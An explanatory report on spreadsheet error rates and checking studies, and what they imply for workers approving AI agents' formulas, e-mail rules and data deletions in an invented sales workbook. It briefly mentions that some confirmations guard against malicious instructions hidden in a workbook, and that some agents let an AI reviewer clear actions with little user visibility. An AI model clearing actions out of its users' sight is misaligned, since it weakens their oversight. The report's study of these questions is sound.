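# Spreadsheet error research and office workers' approval of AI-proposed formulas, automations and data operations

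## What office workers program, and what AI agents ask them to approve

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a number, a piece of text or a formula that computes a value from other cells. Office workers have used spreadsheets since the 1980s for budgets, forecasts and commissions, and researchers have spent most of that time measuring how often the results are wrong. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks in software, have recently begun to write the formulas, set up automatic e-mails and clean the data, while the office worker approves. Approval here means a person's decision to let a proposed formula, plan, step or data change go ahead. The older studies mostly watched people build spreadsheets or check ones built by others. How far their findings apply to approval depends on what a formula is and how much of it the approver sees.

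### Why a formula is a program

Suppose cells A1 to A10 hold ten numbers and someone wants their square roots in column B. She types `=SQRT(A1)` into B1. `A1` is a reference, which identifies a cell by column and row, and the formula uses whatever value that cell currently holds. If she copies B1 into B2, the copy becomes `=SQRT(A2)`, because the spreadsheet treats the reference as a position relative to the formula (same row, one column to the left). Dragging the corner of B1 down to B10 fills the remaining cells the same way. A range such as `A1:A10` refers to a block of cells, and `=SUM(A1:A10)` adds up their values.

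*Calculation View* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) uses the square-root example to show how much this method requires the user to do by hand. She has to stop dragging at the right row. If she stops early, some rows get no formula, and if she later changes the formula, she has to update every copy herself. The workbook usually holds no record of which cells she meant to include. A range has the same weakness. Unless the user has set the data up as a table, a sum over last month's rows generally doesn't expand to include new rows added below them.

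Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, define a program as a set of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. By this definition, a formula is a program because it will also calculate results for inputs entered later. So is an e-mail rule that files messages by sender. *Excel as a Turing-complete Functional Programming Environment* (2023) argues that calling a spreadsheet a program "is not a metaphor", and that denying it only makes a badly built program more likely.

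Spreadsheets differ from other kinds of program in that their users rarely look at the code. A cell displays its result, and users see its formula in a bar above the grid only when they select that cell. Excel can display every formula in place of its value, but as Sarkar and colleagues point out, most formulas are wider than their cells, so the display cuts them off. Cell addresses also don't describe what the cells contain. A reader of `=F12*J1` cannot tell that J1 holds a tax rate, and someone who types `J2` by mistake has still typed a valid address. Excel lets authors give cells names such as `TaxRate`, but few do.

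Errors in conventional software often cause a crash, but a faulty spreadsheet usually just displays a wrong number, which its users may not recognise as wrong. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, call these silent errors, and argue that spreadsheet authors have therefore lacked the feedback that taught professional programmers to test.

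### End-user programmers

End-user programmers are people who write formulas, rules or scripts to get their own work done, rather than as a profession. They far outnumber professional programmers. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas or queries.

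Ko and colleagues distinguish end-user programming from professional development by the program's purpose, largely regardless of the programmer's skill. An accountant who tracks a family loan in a spreadsheet is doing end-user programming, but one who maintains a tax workbook for a whole firm has moved some way towards professional development. Professionals write programs for other people, so they tend to write down requirements and test carefully. End-user programmers write programs as a means to some other goal. They keep their requirements in their heads and change them as they work, and they test little and with too much confidence. A person deciding whether to approve an agent's formula will therefore often have no written statement of what the formula should do.

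Nardi and Miller (1991), in *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, interviewed 11 spreadsheet users. The interviewees were business professionals and engineers, rather than partly trained programmers, who knew their own fields well and were often neutral about computers. Most of the spreadsheets in the offices studied were joint work. Betty, the chief financial officer of an eight-person company, built her own models and asked Buzz, a programmer, for help with graphs and harder formulas. An AI agent can fill Buzz's role, but it may also build the whole workbook, whereas Buzz added small pieces to one that Betty had designed and understood.

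### Planning, execution and omission errors

It is most useful to classify a wrong formula by whether its author made the mistake in planning the calculation or in entering it. A planning error means that the author intended the wrong calculation, such as basing commission on list prices when the contract specifies discounted prices. An execution error means that the author intended the right calculation but entered it wrongly, for instance by clicking J2 instead of J1. Aurigemma and Panko put the boundary between the two at the moment the author begins to fill the cell. An omission error leaves out something the calculation needs, such as the bonus for sales above a quota.

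Much of the older evidence uses Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson's 1996 scheme, which sorts errors that change a final value into mechanical, logic and omission errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes mechanical errors as simple slips, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. These are execution errors. Logic errors are mostly planning errors, but the category covers both choosing the wrong method and writing a formula that fails to carry out the right one. A misplaced bracket, for example, could be either a planning or an execution error.

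Omissions can fall on either side of the distinction, since an author may never have thought of the quota bonus, or may have meant to add it and forgotten. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) later judged the omission category too narrow and also split mechanical errors into slips of the hand and lapses of memory. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) includes omissions in a wider class of modelling errors, which are errors in the design of the whole calculation.

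Anyone who classifies errors in a finished spreadsheet has to guess what the author was thinking. Panko and Halverson each classified the same 209 errors and at first disagreed about only one, made by three students who had added expenses to revenue to get income. One researcher took this for faulty logic and the other for a slip. They settled on a slip, although faulty logic would have produced the same formula.

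The distinction matters because the kinds of error leave different traces. A careful reader can find a reference to the wrong cell in the formula. A wrong plan leaves much less evidence, because the formula does exactly what its author wanted, and a missing item may leave none. Panko therefore advises checkers to look at the requirements and the design as well as the spreadsheet. Working in a group does not always help, either. When Panko and Halverson watched groups of students, they saw that members often ignored a teammate's correct warning about certain errors, which the researchers named Cassandra errors.

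A qualitative error is a flaw that does no harm yet. For example, if someone types a 5% rate directly into a formula instead of referring to a cell that contains it, the result is correct at first but will be wrong if the rate changes and nobody updates the formula.

The best-known case of a formula with the wrong range is in a spreadsheet by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In 2010 they reported that average annual growth since the Second World War was −0.1% in advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, reworked the data and got 2.2%. Part of the gap came from a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 when the data ran to row 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark (Retraction Watch, *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet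 error*, 2013).

Restoring the five rows omitted by the famous range error raises the average only from −0.1% to 0.2%, according to the New Statesman. Most of the remaining difference came from years of data that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out, and from their decision to weight countries equally, however many years each contributed. They conceded the spreadsheet error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. This is roughly what one would expect from the taxonomy. Anyone who checks the formula can see that its range stops five rows short, but deciding whether equal weighting was a planning error requires an argument about economics.

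### What an approver sees

Spreadsheet agents differ considerably in what they show the user and when. By default, Copilot in Excel changes the workbook directly while the user follows its reasoning in a side pane and can press Stop, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* as of August 2026. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of this agent that ends its run with a summary of findings and changes. The user then decides whether to keep the work or undo it.

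Claude for Excel, Anthropic's add-in, also leaves much of the review until after the edit. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* describes an agent that highlights every cell it updates, adds explanatory comments and warns the user before overwriting existing data. It also asks for confirmation before using certain functions, including those that fetch outside data, run code or access the file system. These confirmations guard against malicious instructions hidden in a workbook and do not cover an ordinary `SUM` over too few rows. Anthropic tells users to review all changes and recommends against relying on the tool for audit-critical calculations without verification.

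A user can also ask for a plan before anything changes. Microsoft announced a plan mode for Copilot in Excel in April 2026. Kumar and colleagues built the prototype behind it and describe how the prototype works. If the user asks for a household budget, for example, the agent asks about the time period and sources of income, then lists the steps it intends to take. The user can edit, reorder or delete steps, or run the plan only up to a chosen step and check the result before continuing. The researchers told the agent to keep to seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level implementation detail. A plan is therefore quick to read, but it would normally not include cell ranges. Claude for Excel can also present a plan, but Kumar and colleagues found that it does so at its own discretion and that the plan does not stay on screen as a separate item.

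Some products instead ask for approval before each action. *Agent modes and approvals*, Coherent's documentation for its workbook agent, describes prompts that give details of an action, such as clearing a range or deleting a sheet, and let the user approve, reject or skip it. The agent also has a mode with fewer interruptions for tasks the user trusts.

General-purpose agents that work across files, e-mail and the web mostly use a simpler prompt to allow or deny an action. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them at least sometimes interrupted the user with frequent decisions. Two of these, Claude and Codex, also appeared to let an AI reviewer clear some actions, with little transparency or control for the user. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser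 in the fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode. With an allow-or-deny prompt, the user decides whether the agent may act, but may have little on screen to judge whether the action is correct.

### Three proposals in a sales workbook

This report uses one invented case from here on. A sales manager keeps a workbook with one sale per row, in rows 2 to 512, and asks an agent to work out commission, chase unpaid bills and tidy the data. The agent makes three proposals.

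(a) **The commission formula** is `=SUM(F2:F480)*J1`, where column F holds the sale amounts and J1 the commission rate. The range leaves out the last 32 rows of sales. If sales average $1,000 in both the included and omitted rows and the rate is 5%, the cell shows $23,950 instead of $25,550, and the lower figure doesn't look odd. The taxonomy depends on a kind of intention that an agent doesn't have, so it makes sense to judge the formula by what the manager asked for. She asked for commission on all sales, so this is an execution error.

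(b) **The reminder rule** e-mails every customer with an unpaid balance. It is a trigger-action rule, an automation of the form "when this happens, do that". It has no condition about due dates, which is an omission error, so a customer who received an invoice yesterday, with 30 days to pay, gets a reminder today. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365*, drafts in Outlook wait for the user's consent, but the manager approves a standing rule only once, and it then acts on balances that nobody has seen yet.

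(c) **The duplicate deletion** removes rows that share a customer name. Requests like this are routine; one of Anthropic's sample prompts is "Find and remove duplicate rows, keeping the most recent". The prompt doesn't define a duplicate. Matching on name alone merges two customers with the same name, and in a workbook with one sale per row, it also deletes all but one of each repeat customer's purchases. This is a planning error because the criterion itself is wrong, even though every deletion follows it.

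How much of this reaches the manager depends on the product. For the commission formula, the four forms of approval would look roughly like this:

| Form of approval | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Summary after the edit | A commission figure, perhaps in a highlighted cell with a comment; the range appears if she selects the cell |
| Plan | A step such as "calculate commission on all sales", with no range |
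| Single step | The formula with `F2:F480`, if the prompt includes it, but not necessarily the last row of the data |
| Allow-or-deny prompt | A request to edit the workbook |

Only the single step is likely to show her the faulty range before the change, and she still has to know or find out that the data run to row 512. The plan is arguably misleading, since its wording is correct but the formula that follows is wrong. For the duplicate deletion, the plan could well be more useful than the single step, because a plan that mentions matching on customer name exposes the faulty criterion, while a prompt to delete 140 rows may not.

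## How often spreadsheets contain errors

The wrong range in the sales manager's commission formula is one faulty cell in a workbook that may hold hundreds of formulas. Researchers have measured errors both by cell and by spreadsheet. The cell error rate, which is the share of formula cells with an error of their own, is typically between about 1% and 5%. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error is far higher, and a figure of 94% has circulated for some twenty years. Both rates are for spreadsheets made by people and depend heavily on what the researchers counted as an error.

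Researchers normally count an error once, in the cell where it arises. If a payroll total draws on a faulty commission cell, the total is also wrong, but they don't count it as another error. Aurigemma and Panko call this the "original sin" method and describe it as almost universal.

### Errors in newly built spreadsheets

In a development experiment, researchers describe a business problem in words, ask people to build a spreadsheet for it, and compare the results with a known solution. They can therefore find every error, whereas checks of spreadsheets in daily use may miss some.

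In the best-known early study, in 1987, Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet developers to build three spreadsheets each. The developers were IBM professionals with one to five years' experience, according to Kruck and Sheetz's *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that 44% of the 27 spreadsheets (12) contained errors when omissions are excluded, and 63% (17) when they are included. Brown and Gould also videotaped the sessions and recorded keystrokes, and they noticed that the developers spent little time planning before they started, according to Powell, Baker and Lawson's *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008).

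Panko pools 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone on a variety of tasks. On average they got 3.9% of cells wrong. Powell and colleagues list cell error rates from 2% to 17% in individual experiments. Some of that spread comes from differences in what was counted. The 17% is from an experiment that looked only at cells linking one worksheet to another, which are probably harder than average. Two other studies, with rates of 9.3% and 21%, counted errors before people had a chance to correct them, so their rates are a poor guide to errors in finished spreadsheets.

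Programmers make errors at similar rates. Panko compares the spreadsheet figures with four large sets of industrial code inspections, in which teams of programmers read through software and found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. The comparison is approximate because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell are different units, but it supports his view that people make errors at similar rates in any task of similar difficulty. According to Aurigemma and Panko, software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, and reduce the error rate to between 0.1% and 0.2% of lines before release. Spreadsheet authors rarely test or inspect their work to a comparable extent.

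Experience helps less than one might expect, though the evidence is thin. Panko and Ralph Sprague gave students a deliberately simple task, pricing the construction of two walls. Undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience in 2.1%, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience in 1.1%. Panko reports no significant difference between the groups, but the experienced group had only 17 members, so a real halving of the error rate could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. He later cites research from other fields that found inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones.

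Working in groups had mixed results. In one experiment by Panko and Halverson, 86% of people working alone produced a spreadsheet with errors, compared with 27% of groups of three. In an earlier experiment, 79% of individuals, 78% of pairs and 64% of groups of four did so.

The types of error people make matter to anyone who has to approve a formula. When Panko and Halverson classified the errors in one of their experiments, 45% were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical slips. The mix depends on the task. In the wall experiment, 53% of errors were omissions, mostly because the instructions gave the number of workers, days and hours in just two sentences and people forgot one of those numbers. Panko treats that figure as an anomaly.

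### How small error rates add up

A rate of 2% or 4% per cell sounds tolerable, but most results in a spreadsheet depend on many cells. Suppose each formula has the same chance e of being wrong. Its chance of being right is 1 − e. Two formulas are both right with a chance of (1 − e) × (1 − e), and n formulas are all right with a chance of (1 − e)ⁿ. In every other case at least one is wrong, so the chance E of a bottom-line error, a wrong value in a result the spreadsheet was built to produce, is

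E = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 2%, a spreadsheet with 25 formulas has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁵). With 100 formulas, the chance rises to about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). *Thinking is Bad* gives the same 87% in its table, but its text misprints the formula for this probability as Cᴺ, where C is the error rate, which would make errors rarer as spreadsheets grew.

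The formula makes three strong assumptions. It treats errors as independent, so a mistake in one cell doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. It assumes that every error affects the final result, although a real error may be in a side calculation that nobody uses, or may cancel out another error. It also gives every cell the same error rate, e. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) argues that e should vary with each cell's complexity, because a long nested formula can go wrong in more ways than a simple sum.

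Copied formulas are the most obvious case in which errors are not independent. Someone who writes one formula and drags it down 500 rows has made one decision, so n should include only formulas that are not copies. The Register (2006) reported that the actuary Louise Pryor calculated the risk this way. She assumed that 1% of unique formulas contain errors and that a spreadsheet has 150 to 350 unique formulas, which gave a 78% to 97% chance that a given spreadsheet contains an error.

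How well does the formula do in practice? The earlier experiment by Panko and Halverson allows a rough test, since the model solution had 42 cells and Panko reports both rates for each size of group:

| Working | Cells with errors | Faulty spreadsheets predicted by the formula | Faulty spreadsheets observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.6% | 91% | 79% |
| In pairs | 3.8% | 80% | 78% |
| In fours | 1.9% | 55% | 64% |

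The predictions are off by up to 12 percentage points, some too high and some too low, which is fairly accurate for such a crude model. The same arithmetic would apply to formulas written by an AI agent, but it would need a separate measurement of e. An agent that misread a request might repeat the mistake across many cells, making its errors less independent than the model assumes.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

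Field audits examine spreadsheets that organisations actually rely on. Panko combines six sets of audits and inspections, covering 85 spreadsheets, and reports that the checkers found errors in 94% of them. The work often took several days per spreadsheet. The auditors included the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, the consultancy Mercer and the British customs and tax authority, and they were looking for quite different things:

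| Auditor or inspector | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | Errors found by a three-person inspection team |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | Errors found by rebuilding the model in other software |
| British tax authority | 7 | 86% | Errors that meant more tax was due |
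| Mercer | 30 | 100% | Issues that auditors raised on a first version |

The commission formula would pass some of these tests and fail others. It understates the commission by about 6%, so the error would exceed Coopers & Lybrand's threshold if the commission were the workbook's main result. The tax authority might well have ignored it.

Panko's choice of audits also raises the figure. In 2000 he listed seven audits, some of them older, covering 367 spreadsheets, of which only 24% had errors. Most of the 367 were tax spreadsheets from a 1992 exercise that counted only errors requiring additional tax and found them in 11%. Panko argues that most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of errors. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but the remaining sample consists largely of models that somebody considered worth an expensive audit, and these may be larger and more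 complicated than an ordinary office workbook.

The cell error rate from the same literature is less well supported. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* gives an average of 5.2%, from a slightly larger pool of 88 spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues point out that only 43 of these had a cell error rate, and that 30 of the 43 were Mercer's. Mercer's auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of unique formulas in the first version they saw of each model. The report on this work didn't define an issue, and the developers then revised each model six times on average. The other 13 spreadsheets average about 1.3%.

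*An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports errors in 47 of 50 completed workbooks (94%) and in 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells (1.79%). The workbooks came from the web and from organisations including a bank, a college and an energy company. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours' training. They ran two error-checking programs over each workbook, looked at maps of its structure, and then read every formula they had not yet reviewed.

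A single audit found at least one error in 94% of workbooks and errors in 1.79% of cells, two figures that people tend to quote against each other. The median workbook had 1,294 formulas, so a workbook can easily contain an error even when the error rate per cell is well below 2%.

The 1.79% figure includes a lot that many people wouldn't call an error. The largest category, with 2,111 cells, was hard-coding, or numbers typed directly into formulas. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) explains that the researchers distinguished hard-coded cells that gave a wrong result from those that gave a correct one but were poor practice. Their published estimates range from 0.8% or 0.9% to 1.8%, depending on the definition of an error. Excluding all hard-coding gives about 1.0%.

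Errors were also very unevenly spread. One workbook had 1,711 error cells, more than a third of the total, while half of the faulty workbooks had 41 or fewer. An average cell error rate is therefore a poor estimate for any particular workbook.

Newer counts are hard to find. An August 2024 press release, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), presented the old figure as a new result. The study behind it, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), reviews 122 papers published up to June 2022. It audited no spreadsheets, and its introduction takes "about 94%" from earlier work. The press release appears to have added the word "critical", since the review reports only that the spreadsheets contained faults.

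### Whether laboratory rates apply to offices

Powell and colleagues doubt that error rates from laboratory experiments apply to working spreadsheets. Experimental spreadsheets are usually small, and one person builds them quickly and hardly uses them again. A working spreadsheet is often large, and several people may develop it over a long period and correct errors they notice as they use it. Its developers also tend to know the business better than a student working from a word problem. Powell and colleagues also object that studies define errors differently, or not at all, and often don't describe their method for finding them. They conclude that the literature cannot support a reliable estimate of the error rate in working spreadsheets, although they don't think the true rate is negligible.

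Aurigemma and Panko reply that Powell's team probably missed many errors. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each workbook, including the time to record and classify errors, and they didn't talk to the people who had built it. Without knowing what a workbook was for, they would have struggled to spot planning errors. Aurigemma and Panko had reason to expect many such errors, since planning errors made up 84% of the 97 errors they counted in 44 spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier experiment.

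The complaint about time is the weaker part of this reply. Software inspectors can cover roughly 100 to 200 lines an hour, and the median workbook in Powell's sample had between 105 and 193 unique formulas, depending on which program counted them. Three hours could be enough for a workbook of that size, but not for the largest, which had more than 4,000 unique formulas.

The point about missing context is much stronger, and the audit's results seem to support it. Powell and colleagues recorded 483 separate errors, counting an error and its copies as one, and only 13 were omissions. That is under 3%, against 31% in Panko and Halverson's experiment. The auditors had never seen the requirements, and it seems more likely that they couldn't tell what was missing than that office workers leave out fewer things than students do. Powell and colleagues also say that their method targeted only certain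 types of error and wasn't guaranteed to find them all.

Laboratory and field error rates also differ partly because they count different things. If someone copies a wrong formula so that it appears in ten cells, the field audit's 1.79% counts ten error cells, and its denominator includes every copy of the correct formulas too. Laboratory tasks involve far less copying. The medians, about 7 separate errors and 105 to 193 unique formulas per workbook, give a rough error rate of 4% to 7%, or 2% to 4% after removing hard-coding in proportion to its share of all errors. Dividing one median by another is crude, and the median of 7 excludes the three workbooks without errors. Still, the result falls within the range of the laboratory studies, so the rates at which people get formulas wrong in the laboratory and the field may be closer than the headline figures suggest.

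An error rate per separately written formula is more useful for the sales manager, because she approves a formula once and then copies it or lets the agent fill it down. A reasonable estimate is that 2% to 4% of the formulas people write contain errors. The field audits probably understate planning errors and omissions, the kinds of error in her reminder rule and duplicate deletion.

### How much the errors matter

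Neither the share of faulty spreadsheets nor the cell error rate measures harm. A workbook whose only flaw is one hard-coded constant may count as faulty even if its result is correct, just like a workbook that overstates profits by millions. In their review, Powell and colleagues found essentially no research on the impact of errors, and most of the evidence they could cite was anecdotal.

Their follow-up study was an early attempt to fill this gap. They examined 25 workbooks from five organisations and this time discussed their findings with the people involved. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. A commentary on the study, *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008), misprints this as 177. By the commentary's count, 79 of the errors changed a value in the workbook and the rest did not.

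In the workbooks where errors had an effect, the largest error in each ranged from $0.22 million to $110 million. These largest errors add up to more than $259 million, with one workbook accounting for over 40% of the sum. The total measures wrong figures in spreadsheets, not money the organisations lost, since an error in a forecast costs money only if somebody acts on it. All five workbooks from one organisation had no errors, and Powell and his co-authors called them "works of art". The commentary suggests that a serious software engineering process lay behind them, but doesn't identify it.

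The effect of errors on results also varied in other audits. Hicks's team found 45 errors in a large capital budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX, which together put the results off by only 1.2%. Lukasik found a 16% error in the results of one of his two spreadsheets. Markus Clermont's team found 1,832 error cells in three large accounting workbooks at an industrial firm. Only 241 of these were quantitative errors, and the team saw no wrong result big enough to severely damage the company.

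Professional auditors disagree about how common serious errors are. Consultants whom Panko interviewed in 2003 put the share of spreadsheets with serious errors at about 5%, whereas KPMG had reported major errors in 91%. The difference is too large to come from the spreadsheets alone. The auditors most likely meant different things by "serious" and "major", and Powell and colleagues note that few of these sources defined their terms.

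## How many errors people find when they check a spreadsheet

Panko reports that one person checking a spreadsheet finds 60% of its errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. These experiments are the closest older counterpart to approving AI-proposed formulas, because the participants read formulas that somebody else had written. But their task was probably easier than an approver's, because the researchers had told them to look for errors and they had no other work to do.

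### Experiments with planted errors

Most of the experiments use seeded errors: researchers put errors in some of a spreadsheet's cells and ask participants to find them. The researchers therefore know how many errors there are to find, which nobody knows about a working spreadsheet. However, a detection rate ignores false alarms, so a checker who marked every cell as wrong would score 100%.

Galletta and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 1993, with six simple spreadsheets. According to *Thinking is Bad*, individual checkers in this and two later experiments found 50% to 60% of the planted errors. Powell and colleagues report that participants in Galletta's experiment who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers. People can presumably rework the numbers in a small spreadsheet by hand, but the sales manager can't do that for 511 rows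 of sales. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt is safe just because it displays the formula.

Howe and Simkin (2006) gave a larger spreadsheet exercise to 228 students, who found 67% of the errors. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted the workbook from that exercise, which covers a company's payroll, office expenses and five-year projections. They planted 42 errors and asked participants to find and correct them. The 13 professionals, most of them accountants or financial analysts, corrected 72% of the errors, while the 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%.

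| Type of error | Number planted by Bishop and McDaid | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students | Found by Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

The clerical errors lower both of Bishop and McDaid's totals. Excluding them, the professionals corrected about 77% of the errors and the students 63%. Howe and Simkin told their students that there might be spelling mistakes, and the students found 66% of them. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in clerical errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. What checkers find evidently depends a good deal on what they think they should look for, and approval prompts usually include no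 guidance on that.

### Looking at a cell and still missing the error

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each participant selected and for how long. The more cells people inspected, the more errors they corrected. The number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected (R² = 0.64) when selecting a cell for more than 0.3 seconds counted as inspecting it, and 61% when the minimum was one second.

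Part of this relationship is automatic. Any cell a participant edited counted as inspected, so each correction could raise both numbers. People who are good at finding errors may also be more thorough in general. It is still plausible that coverage itself matters, because Excel normally shows a formula only when the user selects its cell.

Selecting the right cell was often not enough. One formula tested whether expenses exceeded a limit:

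`=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")`

The limit should have been 70,000, as stated in a note on the spreadsheet. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals visited the cell twice. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds there on the first visit and 12 on the second, and none of them made the correction on the second visit. The others spent slightly less time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic so easily that they didn't read the number closely. That may be right, but the gap between 38% and 58% amounts to only two or three people in a group of 13.

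A second formula contained two errors. It took a figure from another worksheet and multiplied it by four to turn a quarterly amount into a yearly one. The reference pointed to the wrong cell, and the correct cell already held a yearly amount, so the multiplication was also wrong. Again 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with only 12% of the students. Another 46% of the professionals noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly, and two-thirds of this group fixed the reference but left the multiplication in place. Detection rates therefore overstate how many errors a check removes. An approver who spots a problem and tells the agent how to fix it could easily make the same kind of mistake.

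The professionals took an average of 28 minutes to check a workbook of three worksheets, and the students took 36. Commercial checks take far longer, averaging about 50 hours per person with a team of three to five, according to Aurigemma and Panko. Someone approving an agent's formula during a working day probably won't spend even half an hour on it.

### Which errors people find

Averages hide large differences between types of error. The most detailed breakdown comes from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis, whose results Aurigemma and Panko reproduce. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and recruited 65 people with an average of 6.8 years' spreadsheet experience. They found 37% of the errors on average. He also ran 11 error-checking programs over the same spreadsheet and scored them on each error, with partial credit for near misses. They averaged 27%. These are ten of the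 15 errors:

| Planted error | People who found it | Average score of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| `25` typed instead of `C25` | 55% | 36% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
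| Error in a `VLOOKUP` formula | 6% | 9% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |

More than 40% of the participants missed even the easiest error, and according to Panko nobody found every error. Most of the errors that people found hardest to detect were invisible on the grid or involved a less familiar function. For example, a number stored as text looks like any other number, but a sum over the column skips it. `VLOOKUP`, which fetches a value from a table, has several settings that people can get wrong.

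The sales manager's commission formula, `=SUM(F2:F480)*J1`, has an incomplete range, a type of error that 52% of Anderson's participants found. She therefore has at best an even chance of noticing that the formula stops short of row 512. Her chance is probably lower, because Anderson's participants were looking for errors and laboratory spreadsheets tend to be small. In a small spreadsheet, a checker can compare the range with the data at a glance, but she would have to scroll down several hundred rows or already know where the data end.

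The 58% detection rate for an omitted variable looks surprisingly high. Panko describes omissions as especially dangerous because people so rarely detect them, and *Thinking is Bad* puts the detection rate for modelling errors, which include omissions, at roughly zero. Powell and colleagues report that Teo and Lee-Partridge, in experiments with students, likewise found mechanical errors easiest to detect, then logic errors, then omissions. Most likely, some omissions are easier to notice than others. If a formula for profit subtracts wages but not rent, and the rent is in the next row, a checker can see that it was left out. The sales manager's reminder rule has no condition about due dates, and nothing in the rule suggests that it needs one, so she would have to think of it herself.

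*Thinking is Bad* also gives a detection rate of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, and 40% to 60% for errors in formulas. It describes these rates as rough, and bases them on studies of people building spreadsheets as well as checking them. The rate for slips seems too high for people checking someone else's work, since only 55% of Anderson's participants noticed a `25` that should have been `C25`, and 32% noticed a typing error in the data.

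The same paper reports that people proofreading text catch about 85% to 95% of spelling errors that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". Referring to J2 instead of J1 in a formula is like the second kind of error, because both are valid addresses. In one of Panko's own inspection experiments, people found a smaller share of the errors in long formulas than in short ones. That is a reason to be careful with long formulas, but he warns against checking only those, since a spreadsheet usually has far more short formulas and most of its errors may well be in them.

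### Checking for errors that people really made

Planted errors may not resemble the ones people make by accident. Programmers have known about this problem since the 1970s, when some began to seed programs with errors to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers found 60% of the planted errors, they had supposedly found about 60% of the real ones too. Aurigemma and Panko report that the method worked for errors that are easy to find but failed for difficult ones. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and it is hard to deliberately invent a misunderstanding that someone else would have by accident.

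Aurigemma and Panko therefore used natural errors, which are errors made unintentionally. They took the 44 student spreadsheets mentioned earlier, two-year income forecasts with 97 errors in all. Other students each checked one forecast without knowing whether it contained errors, and wrote down each error they found and how they would fix it.

The checkers found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), including 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors. There were 81 planning errors but only 16 execution errors, so the 69% represents just 11 errors found, and the difference between the two rates could be partly due to chance. The counts are also slightly inconsistent: according to the paper, four errors fitted neither category, but 81 and 16 already make 97.

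The paper gives the number of checkers as 44 in one place and 33 in another. The first figure fits the design, in which each of the 44 spreadsheets had its own checker. If there were only 33 checkers, some errors would have gone unchecked, and the 56% figure would be too low.

A rate of 56% is close to what the experiments with planted errors had found, which is somewhat reassuring about those experiments. But the people and tasks were different, so the comparison can't show that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. The lower rate for planning errors matters more for approval, because it suggests that the sales manager is less likely to object to the wrong criterion in the duplicate deletion than to the wrong range in the commission formula, if she can see both. She has an advantage over the students, though, because she knows that regular customers buy more than once.

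### Error-flagging software

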